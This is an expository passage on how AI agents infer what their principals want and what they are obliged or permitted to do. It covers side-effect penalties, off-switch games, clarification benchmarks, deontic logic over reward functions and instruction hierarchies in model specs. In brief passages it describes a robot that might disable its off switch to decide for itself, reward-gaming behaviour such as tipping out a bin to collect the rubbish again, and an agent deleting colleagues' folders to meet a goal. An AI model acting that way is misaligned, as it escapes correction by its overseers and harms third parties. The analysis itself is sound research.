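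In a harder version, the robot observed terrain only as 50 numbers, none of which stood for lava. The method still helped, but it helped less when the designer had first trained a classifier on the terrains she knew, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The designer was also simulated, so these results don't show how well the assumption in step 2 describes real designers.

Planning for the worst candidate objective applies maximin to the principal's wishes, and it is as cautious about them as it is about the weather. The robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as the lava. It would leave the papers on the desk as long as it couldn't rule out that someone needed them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that doing better would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

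### What an intact vase shows

A known fact can be evidence of what people want, as the high thermostat setting was for Boutilier's robot. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. Because Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that she has been taking care not to break it.

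Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice cares about the vase. The vase is sure to survive if she cares and has a 20% chance of surviving if she doesn't. If the robot finds the vase intact, the probability that she cares rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. A vase on a high shelf would have survived either way, so finding that one intact leaves the probability at 50%.

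The best-outcomes rule would require the agent to keep both vases intact and leave the dust on the shelf. In Shah and colleagues' approach, a fact supports a requirement only if it would have been less likely had Alice not cared about it. The vase in her path would have been less likely to be intact if she hadn't cared, so the agent is required to keep it intact.

The Reward Learning by Simulating the Past algorithm considers every course of action by which Alice could have brought about the present state, assuming that she usually chooses actions that serve her preferences. It then searches for the reward function that best explains the state and adds it, suitably weighted, to the stated one. It needs a model of how the environment changes to distinguish what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway.

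Shah and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds, comparing it with a robot that followed only the stated reward and two that were also penalized for side effects. One was penalized for any change from the starting state's features, and the other for making states unreachable that would have stayed reachable if the robot had done nothing.

| What the robot should do | Stated reward only | Penalty for changed features | Penalty for lost reachability | Inferred preferences |
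|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around a vase in Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid stepping on a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no stated reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when told only to go to a door | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Walk around a vase that Alice had no reason to pass | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

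In the second case, the robot with the penalty for changed features immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. In the last case, the vase was again on the high shelf. This time the robot avoided it, because it didn't know where Alice had started and had to consider routes that led past the vase. If a robot overestimates how long Alice has been acting, it still learns what to avoid, but it may miss tasks. For example, if it thinks she picked only two apples in a hundred steps, it will infer that she doesn't care much about apples.

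Shah and colleagues acknowledge that inferred preferences usually favour keeping things as they are, whereas instructions usually require a change. If the papers have been on the desk for a month, the principal may want them there or may never have got round to clearing them. The method also misses preferences that people have done nothing to satisfy, such as their need for oxygen in the air. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the search through all possible pasts with learned models, and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state.

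### Penalties that defend the status quo

A penalty for side effects doesn't require the robot to infer anything about Alice. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the robot's total reward at each step as the task reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the new state is from a *baseline* state. The choice of baseline affects what the robot protects. β has to be large enough that the robot protects a vase, but small enough that it can still break eggs for an omelette.

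The obvious baseline is the starting state. Using it brings back a milder form of the best-outcomes rule, because the agent tries to preserve every fact about the starting state unless the task reward for changing it is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues show this effect in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The robot takes the dish off the belt because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi.

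In the experiments, a score of 1 meant ideal behaviour and 0 meant interfering with the sushi. A robot with no penalty scored 0.8. When the starting state was the baseline, two of the three measures of change lowered the score to 0. The third measured only whether the robot could return to the baseline. It never could, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect the robot's choices. For the same reason, this measure penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

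Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But suppose the robot's task is to rescue a vase from the belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so after collecting its reward, the robot may put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline.

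Krakovna and colleagues avoid both results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, including the delayed effects of each. This *stepwise inaction* baseline resembles Pearl's rule, which compares an action with leaving things as they are. Both require a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give. If a robot driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the robot isn't penalised for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilt.

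They expected Shah and colleagues' method to interfere in changing environments too, since it also relies on the starting state. The toy train is some evidence against this. The robot attached no value to the train's position, because the train would have been there whatever Alice wanted. But none of the grid worlds includes a case like the sushi, where someone wants an irreversible change to happen.

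### If the agent is wrong about its principal

An agent that reasons from a bad prior can be confidently wrong. Suppose the desk robot puts p at 0.99, but only 80% of such piles are rubbish. It bins them without asking and averages −2.4, whereas asking would have averaged 1.1. Inverse reward design likewise can't be expected to work if no candidate reward function comes close to what the designer wants.

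One response is to consider more candidate goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits AssistanceZero, a system from the same year, with the first scalable solution to assistance games, in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. However, even a very large set can leave out what a particular person wants. Making the robot less certain can also make it less useful, because a robot that is too unsure can't pick out an action worth proposing. In simulations of the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

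The model of the human may also be false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. To allow for human error, they let π(U) be the probability that the human permits an action worth U. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes:

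Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile if the robot is unsure and the human is responsive. For the toddler, both factors in the first term are small.

The desk robot can reach the same conclusion about an adult. If the principal gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and p is 0.95, asking is worth 0.82 and binning the papers is worth 0.9, so the robot bins them. That is right if she is wrong that often, but if the robot has overestimated her error rate, it ignores someone who could have corrected it.

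*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to solve assistance games without assuming that the human is rational. A designer can therefore use a better model of the human, though someone still has to find one. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. In some of them, telling the human more leads the robot to defer less.

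The most serious objection is that deference ends once the agent is confident. The desk robot stops asking above p = 0.975. If its confidence is justified, this is no loss, since at p = 0.99 binning is worth 1.78 and asking 1.48. But people want an off switch largely for cases where a machine is confident and mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the robot in their game has no way to learn about U other than by deferring. If it had one, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

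A designer who doesn't trust the robot's estimate can require it to ask before binning any papers, whatever p is. Always asking is at most 0.5 worse than the robot's best choice on its own, while misplaced confidence can make the result 20 worse. Under this rule, the robot asks because the designer requires it to, rather than because it is uncertain.

### Whether language-model agents ask

Researchers have since extended the idea to language-model agents, as the title of *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) shows. Few of these agents calculate anything like p, but researchers can test whether they ask for clarification when the answer would matter.

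Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tasks on which agents did reasonably well and deleted information from the instructions, which produced 285 incomplete versions. They then ran agents on these to find out which gaps mattered. In some versions the agents always failed, and in others they reliably filled the gap themselves. Five models then attempted the tasks with and without a simulated user who knew the missing information. These are the results for three of them on 100 tasks that involve using software tools. Success means at least one good attempt in three:

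| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success without a user | Success with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

With complete instructions, all three had succeeded on at least 93% of the tasks. The models differed more on code repair. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All these models now have successors, so the figures describe models from the start of 2026.

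The agents asked fewer questions when asking was more of a burden to the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 attempts, it asked the first user 266 questions and the second 124. The gain in its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points with the first user and 16.7 with the second. The desk example also supports asking the busy user less, since a greater burden narrows the range in which asking is best.

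Agents seem to respond only weakly to how much damage they could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, varying how clear the instruction was and how far the damage could spread. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, and cues about the scale of the damage had only a weak effect. The desk example shows why the scale should matter, since a robot that is 98% sure should act when the penalty for a mistake is 20 but ask when it is 200. Agents also tend to make up missing details they need rather than ask for them, according to earlier work that *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews.

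An agent that asks many questions does not necessarily ask useful ones. In the 43 planning tasks of *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32–41% of similar facts that would not. On *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of tasks when it could ask for help. Only 40% of its questions addressed a real gap in its information (precision), and they covered 49% of the gaps (recall).

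Training can make an agent better at deciding whether to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, including those with complete instructions.

The desk example also assumes that the principal answers correctly and that a question does no more than interrupt her. Real people are less helpful than simulated ones. *From Questions to Decisions* collected sessions from 19 participants and found that, after an agent produced a wrong plan, 43% of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Gains measured with simulated users may therefore be too high.

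Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions. When the assistant asked clarifying questions, people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept an error if it concerned something the assistant had asked about, so a principal who has just told the robot which papers to keep may be less likely to check what it threw away.

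## Obligations computed from an AI system's reward function

Inverse reward design treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas of Oregon State University instead take the reward function as given and compute the agent's obligations from it. Their program does this for models with tens of thousands of states. A designer can use it to check whether a reward function gives a system the intended obligations.

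The program works on a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the usual model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each state. The next state depends only on the current state and the action.

Suppose a drone has to carry medicine across a river. It can be in one of three states: at the depot, at the hospital or in the river. At the depot, the drone can fly high, which always gets it to the hospital, or fly low, which gets it there 80% of the time and otherwise lands it in the river. After the flight, it stays where it landed. It earns a reward of 1 for each step at the hospital and nothing in the other states.

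The value of following a policy π from state s is the expected discounted reward:

V_π(s) = E_π[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a drone that reaches the hospital after one step collects 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9. Flying high is therefore worth 9, and flying low is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

### From optimal actions to obligations

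Shea-Blymyer and Abbas unfold the MDP into the branching tree of stit logic. Each visit to a state becomes a moment, each possible run becomes a history, and the discounted sum of a run's rewards is the value of that history. An action K at moment m then has the expected value:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) × max Q(K′)

The sum covers every moment m′ that K may lead to, and the maximum is over the actions K′ available there. *Expected act utilitarian logic* uses this value where Horty's rule uses dominance:

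The agent ought to see to it that A if and only if A is true on every history in every action with the highest Q

An action is optimal in the tree exactly when it is optimal in the MDP. The drone ought to see to it that it reaches the hospital, because flying high is optimal and guarantees that it will get there. The probabilities come from the designer's model of the environment, whereas in the logic of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen they represent the agent's own beliefs.

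Because wind can blow the drone off course, few actions guarantee a particular outcome. The logic therefore allows propositions about probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.75, the drone never enters the playground". An action can guarantee that probability even if it can't guarantee that the drone stays out of the playground.

The formula for Q assumes that the agent will act optimally later, but the definition of the obligation does not. For Professor Procrastinate, accepting the review has a Q of 10, because writing it is the best thing he could do next, and declining has a Q of 6, so he ought to accept. But he has no obligation at this moment to get the review written, because he fails to write it on some of the histories that follow.

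Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add *strategic obligations* to deal with this. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A if A is true on every history that can result from an optimal strategy. A strategy is optimal if it chooses an optimal action at every moment. Under this definition, the professor ought to accept and write, as possibilists hold. The definition suits a trained system that will follow an optimal policy throughout. It is less useful for an agent that will predictably depart from the policy, since neither version ever implies that the professor ought to decline.

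To decide whether a strategic obligation holds, the program uses *model checking*, an automatic method of testing whether a model satisfies a logical formula:

1. It computes an optimal policy for the MDP.
2. It deletes every transition that depends on an action the policy doesn't choose.
3. It checks whether the formula is true in the model that remains, which has chance events but no choices.

The definition covers all optimal policies, but the program breaks ties and checks only one, so it can report an obligation that doesn't exist. For example, if flying low and flying high were equally good and the program picked the high route, it would report an obligation to fly high. It can't miss a real obligation, because a real obligation holds under every optimal policy, including the one the program checks. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose this shortcut for simplicity and note that the program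 could check all optimal policies instead.

A speed test used a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. Checking an obligation took about 25 seconds or less, roughly half as long as checking whether the agent had any policy that would ensure the same proposition. The obligation check was faster because it fixes the optimal policy first, which leaves fewer than 200,000 transitions to examine.

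### An obligation to have a broken window

Suppose the drone has already broken a window at the depot and can't repair it. "The window is broken" is true in all three states, so it is true on every history, including every optimal one. By the definition, the drone ought to see to it that the window is broken. The strategic version gives the same result, because no strategy leads to a history with an intact window.

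Penalizing a broken window in the reward function does not remove the obligation. If the designer adds a penalty of 100 for every step at which the window is broken, either action loses 100 + 90 + 81 + …, or 1,000 in total, so flying high is worth −991 and flying low −992.8. Flying high is still optimal, and the drone still has an obligation to have the window broken, even though this is now the worst feature of every outcome.

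The logic has this problem because it bases obligations on cstit, the plain "sees to it" operator. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) also defines the deliberative operator dstit, but uses cstit for obligations because it "leads to a simpler logic". With cstit, for example, an obligation to ensure A and an obligation to ensure B amount to an obligation to ensure both. The example of the caretaker's broken vase showed that this law would fail if obligations had to concern something that could be false.

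A later program, described in *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021), shows that it is practical to exclude settled facts from an agent's obligations. The program checks whether an agent ought to deliberately see to A. It answers no if A is true on every history, and otherwise tests whether every optimal action guarantees A. The 2024 logic has no operator for deliberately seeing to something (dstit), but a designer could add a similar test by computing the lowest probability of a proposition under any policy. If that probability is already above the required threshold, the threshold is met whatever the agent does.

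The test would not remove everything odd. Suppose the drone's landing always wakes the patients:

| Proposition | True on every history | True on every optimal history | Obligation with cstit | Obligation with the dstit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine arrives | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The window is broken | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The landing wakes the patients | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

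In both versions, the drone ought to see to it that the landing wakes the patients. This is the same side-effect problem as in the case of the dentist's patient and her pain. Similarly, in the 2020 paper, a car that ought to stay in its lane also ought to use whatever amount of energy that involves. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept such a side effect as a necessary condition of the best result, even though it may have nothing to do with why the designer valued that result.

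### Rules for self-driving cars

The two earlier papers use Horty's dominance rule and no probabilities. Both examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of six rules proposed by Mobileye, a division of Intel. The rules are supposed to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translate four of them into logic and leave out the other two as too vague, including "Be careful of areas with limited visibility".

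Even the clearer rules can be read in more than one way. One rule is that a car changing lanes should not have to wait forever for a perfect gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first formalised this as an obligation not to commit to waiting, and a year later as a permission not to wait. Under the second reading, a car that prefers to wait does nothing wrong.

Under the rule "Do not hit someone from behind", the car ought to see to it that there is no such collision. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that this obligation lapses once a collision is inevitable, because no action can then prevent it. They see this as an advantage, since the controller can drop an impossible objective. But an inevitable collision occurs in every history, so the definition of obligation also gives the car an obligation to collide.

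Shea-Blymyer and Abbas offer another version, in which the car ought to refrain from deliberately causing a collision. A car that can't avoid a collision isn't causing it deliberately, so it complies. However, the car also complies if it takes an action that almost always leads to a collision, as long as at least one possible history has no collision. They would leave moment-to-moment safety to a lower-level controller.

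Under the first formalisation of right of way, a car ought to ensure that either it does not proceed or every other car has given way. A different problem arises when the car can't avoid proceeding, for example because it is skidding on a wet road. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if an agent ought to ensure A or B, and A is false on every history, then the agent ought to ensure B. The skidding car therefore ought to make every other car give way, a conclusion they reject as unreasonable.

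They reword the rule so that a car without the right of way does not proceed. But this still means that the car either does not proceed or has the right of way. The same theorem applies, so the skidding car now ought to see to it that it has the right of way.

Under RSS, a car is responsible only for accidents it is involved in. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that this lets a car facilitate accidents between others, for instance by braking so often that the cars behind it run into each other. Their proof relies on a law of dstit by which refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it. Their intuition is sound, but the proof is about actions that guarantee an accident, and repeated braking only makes one more likely.

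#### How the weights change a car's obligations

The 2021 paper also applies the model checker to an existing controller for merging onto a highway. Each transition has a weight that serves as a reward. To compare actions, the program discards any action whose best possible run is worse than an alternative's worst.

In the first model, a reckless driver could cause a collision from almost any state. The controlled car had no obligation to avoid a collision at the next step, because none of its actions could guarantee avoiding one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then modelled the other driver more closely, so that a collision required both aggression from that driver and a refusal to yield by the controlled car. When yielding had a high weight, the car had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. When they changed the weights so that refusing to yield was optimal, the car no longer had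 this obligation and was permitted to drive aggressively.

They also asked whether an ambulance with this controller would be permitted to leave the highway early. Leaving early was permitted in the first model but not in the second, where the weights made it optimal to spend time driving courteously on the highway. Nobody had decided that ambulances should stay on the highway, so a designer might not have noticed the change without running the check.

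### The drone and the playground

The 2024 study includes a larger version of the drone problem, in which a drone carries hazardous biological material to a hospital through high winds. Each action works as intended 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The hospital has a reward of 10 and every other space has a penalty of 1. The shortest route passes over a playground, and the designers want the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

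The drone almost always flies over the playground under the best policy for this reward function. It therefore has a strategic obligation, by the definition, to fly over the playground with high probability. The designers have to impose their requirement separately because it can't be derived from this reward function.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do so by leaving the reward function alone and changing the policy. They tried three methods:

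| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the reward function | Near 0 | 142 |
| Best compliant mixture of the safest and the highest-reward policies | Near 1 | About 110 |
| Raise safety and reward together | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Raise safety if below 0.75, otherwise raise reward | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The last method comes closest to what the designers asked for. It loses about 15% of the original utility and keeps the drone's probability of avoiding the playground near the required 0.75. The probability is that low only because the designers chose that threshold, since the drone could have reached 0.998. The reward function doesn't determine how much risk to the children is acceptable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect the risk that the people affected will accept.

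They also tested the last method on 24 random grid worlds in which the agent didn't know the rewards in advance. Each grid had 144 cells, including ten coins worth 5 points each, which the agent had to avoid with probability above 0.75. During training, a *shield* blocked any action that would break this rule. The average probability of compliance rose but levelled off below the threshold. When the agent learned only from rewards, its policy would have complied less than 20% of the time without the shield, because it had never learned to avoid the coins on its own.

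The policies in this study also have no memory, which limits the norms they can follow sensibly. In one test, the drone was allowed to fly over the playground if it visited a checkpoint where staff inspected its cargo. But its policy had to choose the same action at a given location whether or not the inspection had taken place, so the drone couldn't switch to the faster route afterwards. As a result, visiting the checkpoint reduced the expected utility to below 40.

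The program can also derive what the drone ought to do after something has gone wrong. If the checkpoint has a high reward, the drone ought to head there first. If it slips north towards the playground instead, it ought to return to the start, with at least a 0.6 probability of getting there at the next step. Nobody has to write this second rule, because it follows from the best policy at the drone's new location.

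### What a computed obligation is worth

An agent is obliged to bring about whatever its optimal actions guarantee, and it meets that obligation by acting optimally. An agent that maximises its reward therefore meets all its computed obligations, whatever behaviour earns that reward. If a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it collects, its best policy may be to tip out the bin and collect the rubbish again, which would make tipping out the bin an obligation under this definition.

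The calculation is useful mainly as a test of the reward function. A designer who expects an obligation to leave the bin upright will discover that it is missing before anyone builds the robot. But the designer has to decide which obligations to check, since the program checks one formula at a time and has no information about which obligations people would want.

The result also describes an optimal policy in a model. A trained system may have learned a different policy and may face a world that differs from the model, so a car whose reward favours yielding may still not yield. To find out whether it will, the designer has to check the policy the car actually uses. The same kind of model checker can do this if someone can represent that policy in a form it can check.

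### Keeping norms apart from the mission

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for the policy with the highest mission reward among those that satisfy a norm. Their algorithm starts with a compliant policy, then goes through the states one by one, discarding actions that make compliance too unlikely and switching to the best action that remains. They prove that the basic version ends at a *local optimum*, where no change of action in a single state would raise the reward without breaking the norm.

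A local optimum can be far from the best compliant policy. On a grid with six states, where the robot had to reach a certain cell with probability at least 0.3, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while an exhaustive search found one worth 78.71. Occasional random choices helped the algorithm escape local optima, but with a second norm it still found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. Exhaustive search is impossible for large models, so a designer would not know how much reward the robot was missing.

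The proof that the policy keeps complying also seems to have a gap, because the algorithm tests each action from the state where the robot takes it, not from the start. Suppose the robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.5. It has a 50% chance of getting to a corridor, where its current action always leads to the goal. Another action in the corridor earns more reward but reaches the goal only half the time. Switching to that action passes the test in the corridor, but it lowers the probability of reaching the goal from the start to 0.25.

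#### Whether norms have a hidden reward

Makarova and Abbas give the example of a home care robot that reminds someone to take medicine, helps them shower and makes breakfast. Its mission reward favours finishing these tasks quickly. The norms are that breakfast usually follows the shower, that medicine follows breakfast except on fasting days, and that the person is allowed to linger over coffee. It would be hard to express all this as numerical rewards.

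In stit logic, though, obligations are supposed to come from values. Makarova and Abbas therefore describe the norms as if they came from a second, implicit reward. A policy complies with the norms if it maximises this reward, and the robot chooses the fastest policy that complies. They never construct the implicit reward, and they acknowledge that the idea may be circular. If no reward for individual steps can capture a norm, someone has to assign values to whole histories, and the natural way to do that is to state the norm in logic first.

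For a norm with a threshold, there may be no implicit reward that makes the compliant policies exactly the best ones. If there were such a reward for the drone, the safest policy would have the highest value, because it complies by avoiding the playground 99.8% of the time. A drone that chooses at random before take-off, with an 80% chance of the safest policy and a 20% chance of the fastest, avoids the playground about 80% of the time. This mixed policy also complies, so it would have the highest value too. But its expected value is a weighted average of the two policies' values, so the fastest policy would also need to have the highest value, although it doesn't comply. The argument doesn't apply directly to Makarova and Abbas, who consider only policies that don't randomise, but it does apply to drones like the one in the 2024 study, whose policies may involve chance.

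#### Reasons learned from a judge

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, derives obligations from facts instead of rewards. A robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and others may have fallen into the river, where they will drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot learns *default rules*, which hold unless a more important rule overrides them:

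- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

A known fact appears only in the condition of a rule. "Someone is in the water" gives the robot a reason to attempt a rescue, but the robot is never obliged to make it true. The system uses a shield to block actions that would push someone off. A rescue takes a series of actions, so the robot has a separate part trained to perform it. The robot's ordinary task is to deliver the package, and it sets that aside when it has to rescue someone.

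A *moral judge* teaches the robot these rules by correcting it after a mistake. If the robot ignores someone in the water, the judge tells the robot it had a reason to help. The judge can also teach it which of two rules takes priority when it can't follow both. In the prototype, another program with built-in rules acted as the judge, so the robot learned norms that someone had already written down.

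The hard cases depend on whether the judge is right. Dargasz suggests that a robot might justifiably push one person off the bridge to rescue another. But the first person would then need rescuing too, and ranking one rule above another does not account for the chance that the robot reaches both people in time. To account for it, the robot would again have to compare expected outcomes, this time measured in lives instead of deliveries.

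#### Norms that change from one sentence to the next

People also change the rules they give an agent. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) imagine a user, Karli, who tells her agent, "Do not share my medical records." After getting married, she says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. Later, she says it must tell her children about her health conditions.

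The system checks what Karli permits before it carries out a plan. For sensitive information, it assumes that sharing is forbidden unless she has allowed it. It resolves conflicts between her statements as follows:

- A later, narrower permission makes an exception to an earlier prohibition.
- A later prohibition that covers everything in an earlier permission cancels it.
- A narrower prohibition makes an exception to a permission, whichever came first.
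- If the two only partly overlap, the prohibition applies to the overlap.

So if Karli allows the agent to share her records but tells it not to upset her husband, it may share them only when this won't upset him.

These norms limit what the agent may do but never give it a reason to act. The system treats "you must tell my children" as "you may tell my children", so an agent that never tells them anything breaks no rule. Known facts don't turn into duties, but only because the system creates no duties to act. If Karli wants her children to know, someone still has to give the agent the goal of telling them.

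Olson and colleagues tested the approach with a chat agent called SocialBot, which answers questions about what other users like. It responded correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues. Each dialogue contained two preferences, two norms and one question, and the full set covered the possible kinds of conflict. The test shows that the program applies its rules correctly to simple sentences about one type of action, but not that the rules match what people mean. SocialBot also can't yet weigh one person's wishes against another's.

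## Obligations of AI agents that are given tasks in words

Karli had to give her agent its goal separately from its norms. An agent built on a language model usually gets a goal and a few norms in the same instruction, and has to work out the rest. Suppose an administrator tells such an agent, "Free up space on this server." She adds that she needs 200 GB by six in the morning, when a data import starts, and that she would like tonight's backup to finish. She doesn't mention that three colleagues also keep project folders on the disk.

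### Four known facts about a server

The agent finds three plans that it could carry out before six:

| Plan | Space freed | Does the backup finish? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the administrator's own caches and old logs | 120 GB | Yes |
| Clear them, stop the backup and delete its partial copy | 270 GB | No |
| Clear them and delete the colleagues' folders | 520 GB | Yes |

Boutilier's repaired rule handles three of the known facts well. The agent can't move the import, so it plans around the deadline. It should free space on the full disk and leave the backup running. But it can also delete the colleagues' folders, and the administrator's wishes cover only the space and the backup. Only the third plan, which deletes the folders, satisfies both wishes, so the folders are gone in all the best outcomes and the rule requires the agent to delete them.

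Most people would say that the agent may not delete the colleagues' folders without their agreement. No account based only on the goal and the agent's abilities could reach that verdict. Imagine a second server with the same disk, the same three plans and an administrator with the same wishes, but where the colleagues have told everyone to delete their folders whenever space runs short. Deleting the folders is fine on the second server and wrong on the first, yet such an account has to give the same verdict on both, because the goal and the agent's abilities are the same. The agent may know what the colleagues said, but this knowledge makes no difference unless some rule connects it to what the agent may do.

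The administrator may want her colleagues' files to survive, which would be a reason to group the folders with the backup. But she might be glad to see them go, and her word alone still wouldn't make the deletion acceptable. Any preference for keeping them would also have to be weighed against her other preferences. If the import is worth 10 to her and the folders are worth 3, an agent that follows her preferences should delete them. A ranking based on a legal or moral code could put every unauthorised deletion at the bottom, but its author would have had to write the permissions into it explicitly.

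Listing the folders as something the agent can't change would be riskier. The agent would then predict that they survive whatever it does, and might run a clean-up command that deletes them.

Permission therefore has to be a separate input. A plan is *permitted* if everyone with a right to refuse one of its steps has allowed that step, either directly or through a general rule. The agent then looks for the best plan that is both possible and permitted. On the first server, this excludes the third plan. Under the transmission principle, an agent required to achieve an end is also required to take the means necessary for it. So the agent can't be required to satisfy both of the administrator's wishes, because it isn't permitted to take the only means of doing so.

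The agent can clear the caches and logs, report that it is 80 GB short, and ask the administrator whether the import matters more to her than the backup. It can also suggest that she ask her colleagues about the folders.

An AI agent still needs a default for steps that nobody has mentioned. If it treated silence as refusal, it would have to ask before clearing a cache, but treating silence as consent would let it delete folders without asking.

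### Whose instructions count

Developers publish rules that supply some of these permissions and defaults. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions in five levels:

- *Root* rules come from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- *System* rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products.
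- *Developer* instructions come from whoever builds an application on the model.
- *User* instructions come from the person using it.
- *Guidelines* are defaults that the context alone can override.

An instruction from a higher level overrides one from a lower level, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. Text that the model finds while working, such as a web page or a program's output, has no authority by default.

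OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared it with the earlier text and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* also lists three sources of instructions, or "principals", for its model Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. Anthropic may add guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice. It wants Claude to put these guidelines ahead of more general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution.

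Under OpenAI's rules, a stray file on the server that reads "delete all project folders" would have no authority. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) sometimes allow a model to treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. A note in a colleague's folder that reads "safe to delete after March" might qualify, since its author owns the files.

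The colleagues have no place in either hierarchy. They give the agent no instructions, so ranking instructions can't help it determine what they would allow. The October 2025 Spec protected people like them with a rule that the model should minimize disruptive side effects for non-users as well as for the user.

That rule was previously at root level. The new version moves it to user level and gives clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs between goals, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users can explicitly override rules at this level. thezvi regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for damage to the user's own files. But if the administrator can also waive the rule for her colleagues' files, the protection of those files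 depends on the remaining root-level rules, which now put more emphasis on privacy and obeying the law.

### Means that nobody mentioned

An instruction leaves out most of the steps needed to carry it out. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents as filling in those steps themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The October 2025 Spec barred a model from pursuing goals in ways that its instructions neither state nor logically dictate. For example, it could advise a user about a difficult situation with a peer but never message the peer on its own initiative. This test alone would allow too much on the server, because deleting the folders is the only way to satisfy both of the administrator's wishes, and so her instructions arguably dictate it.

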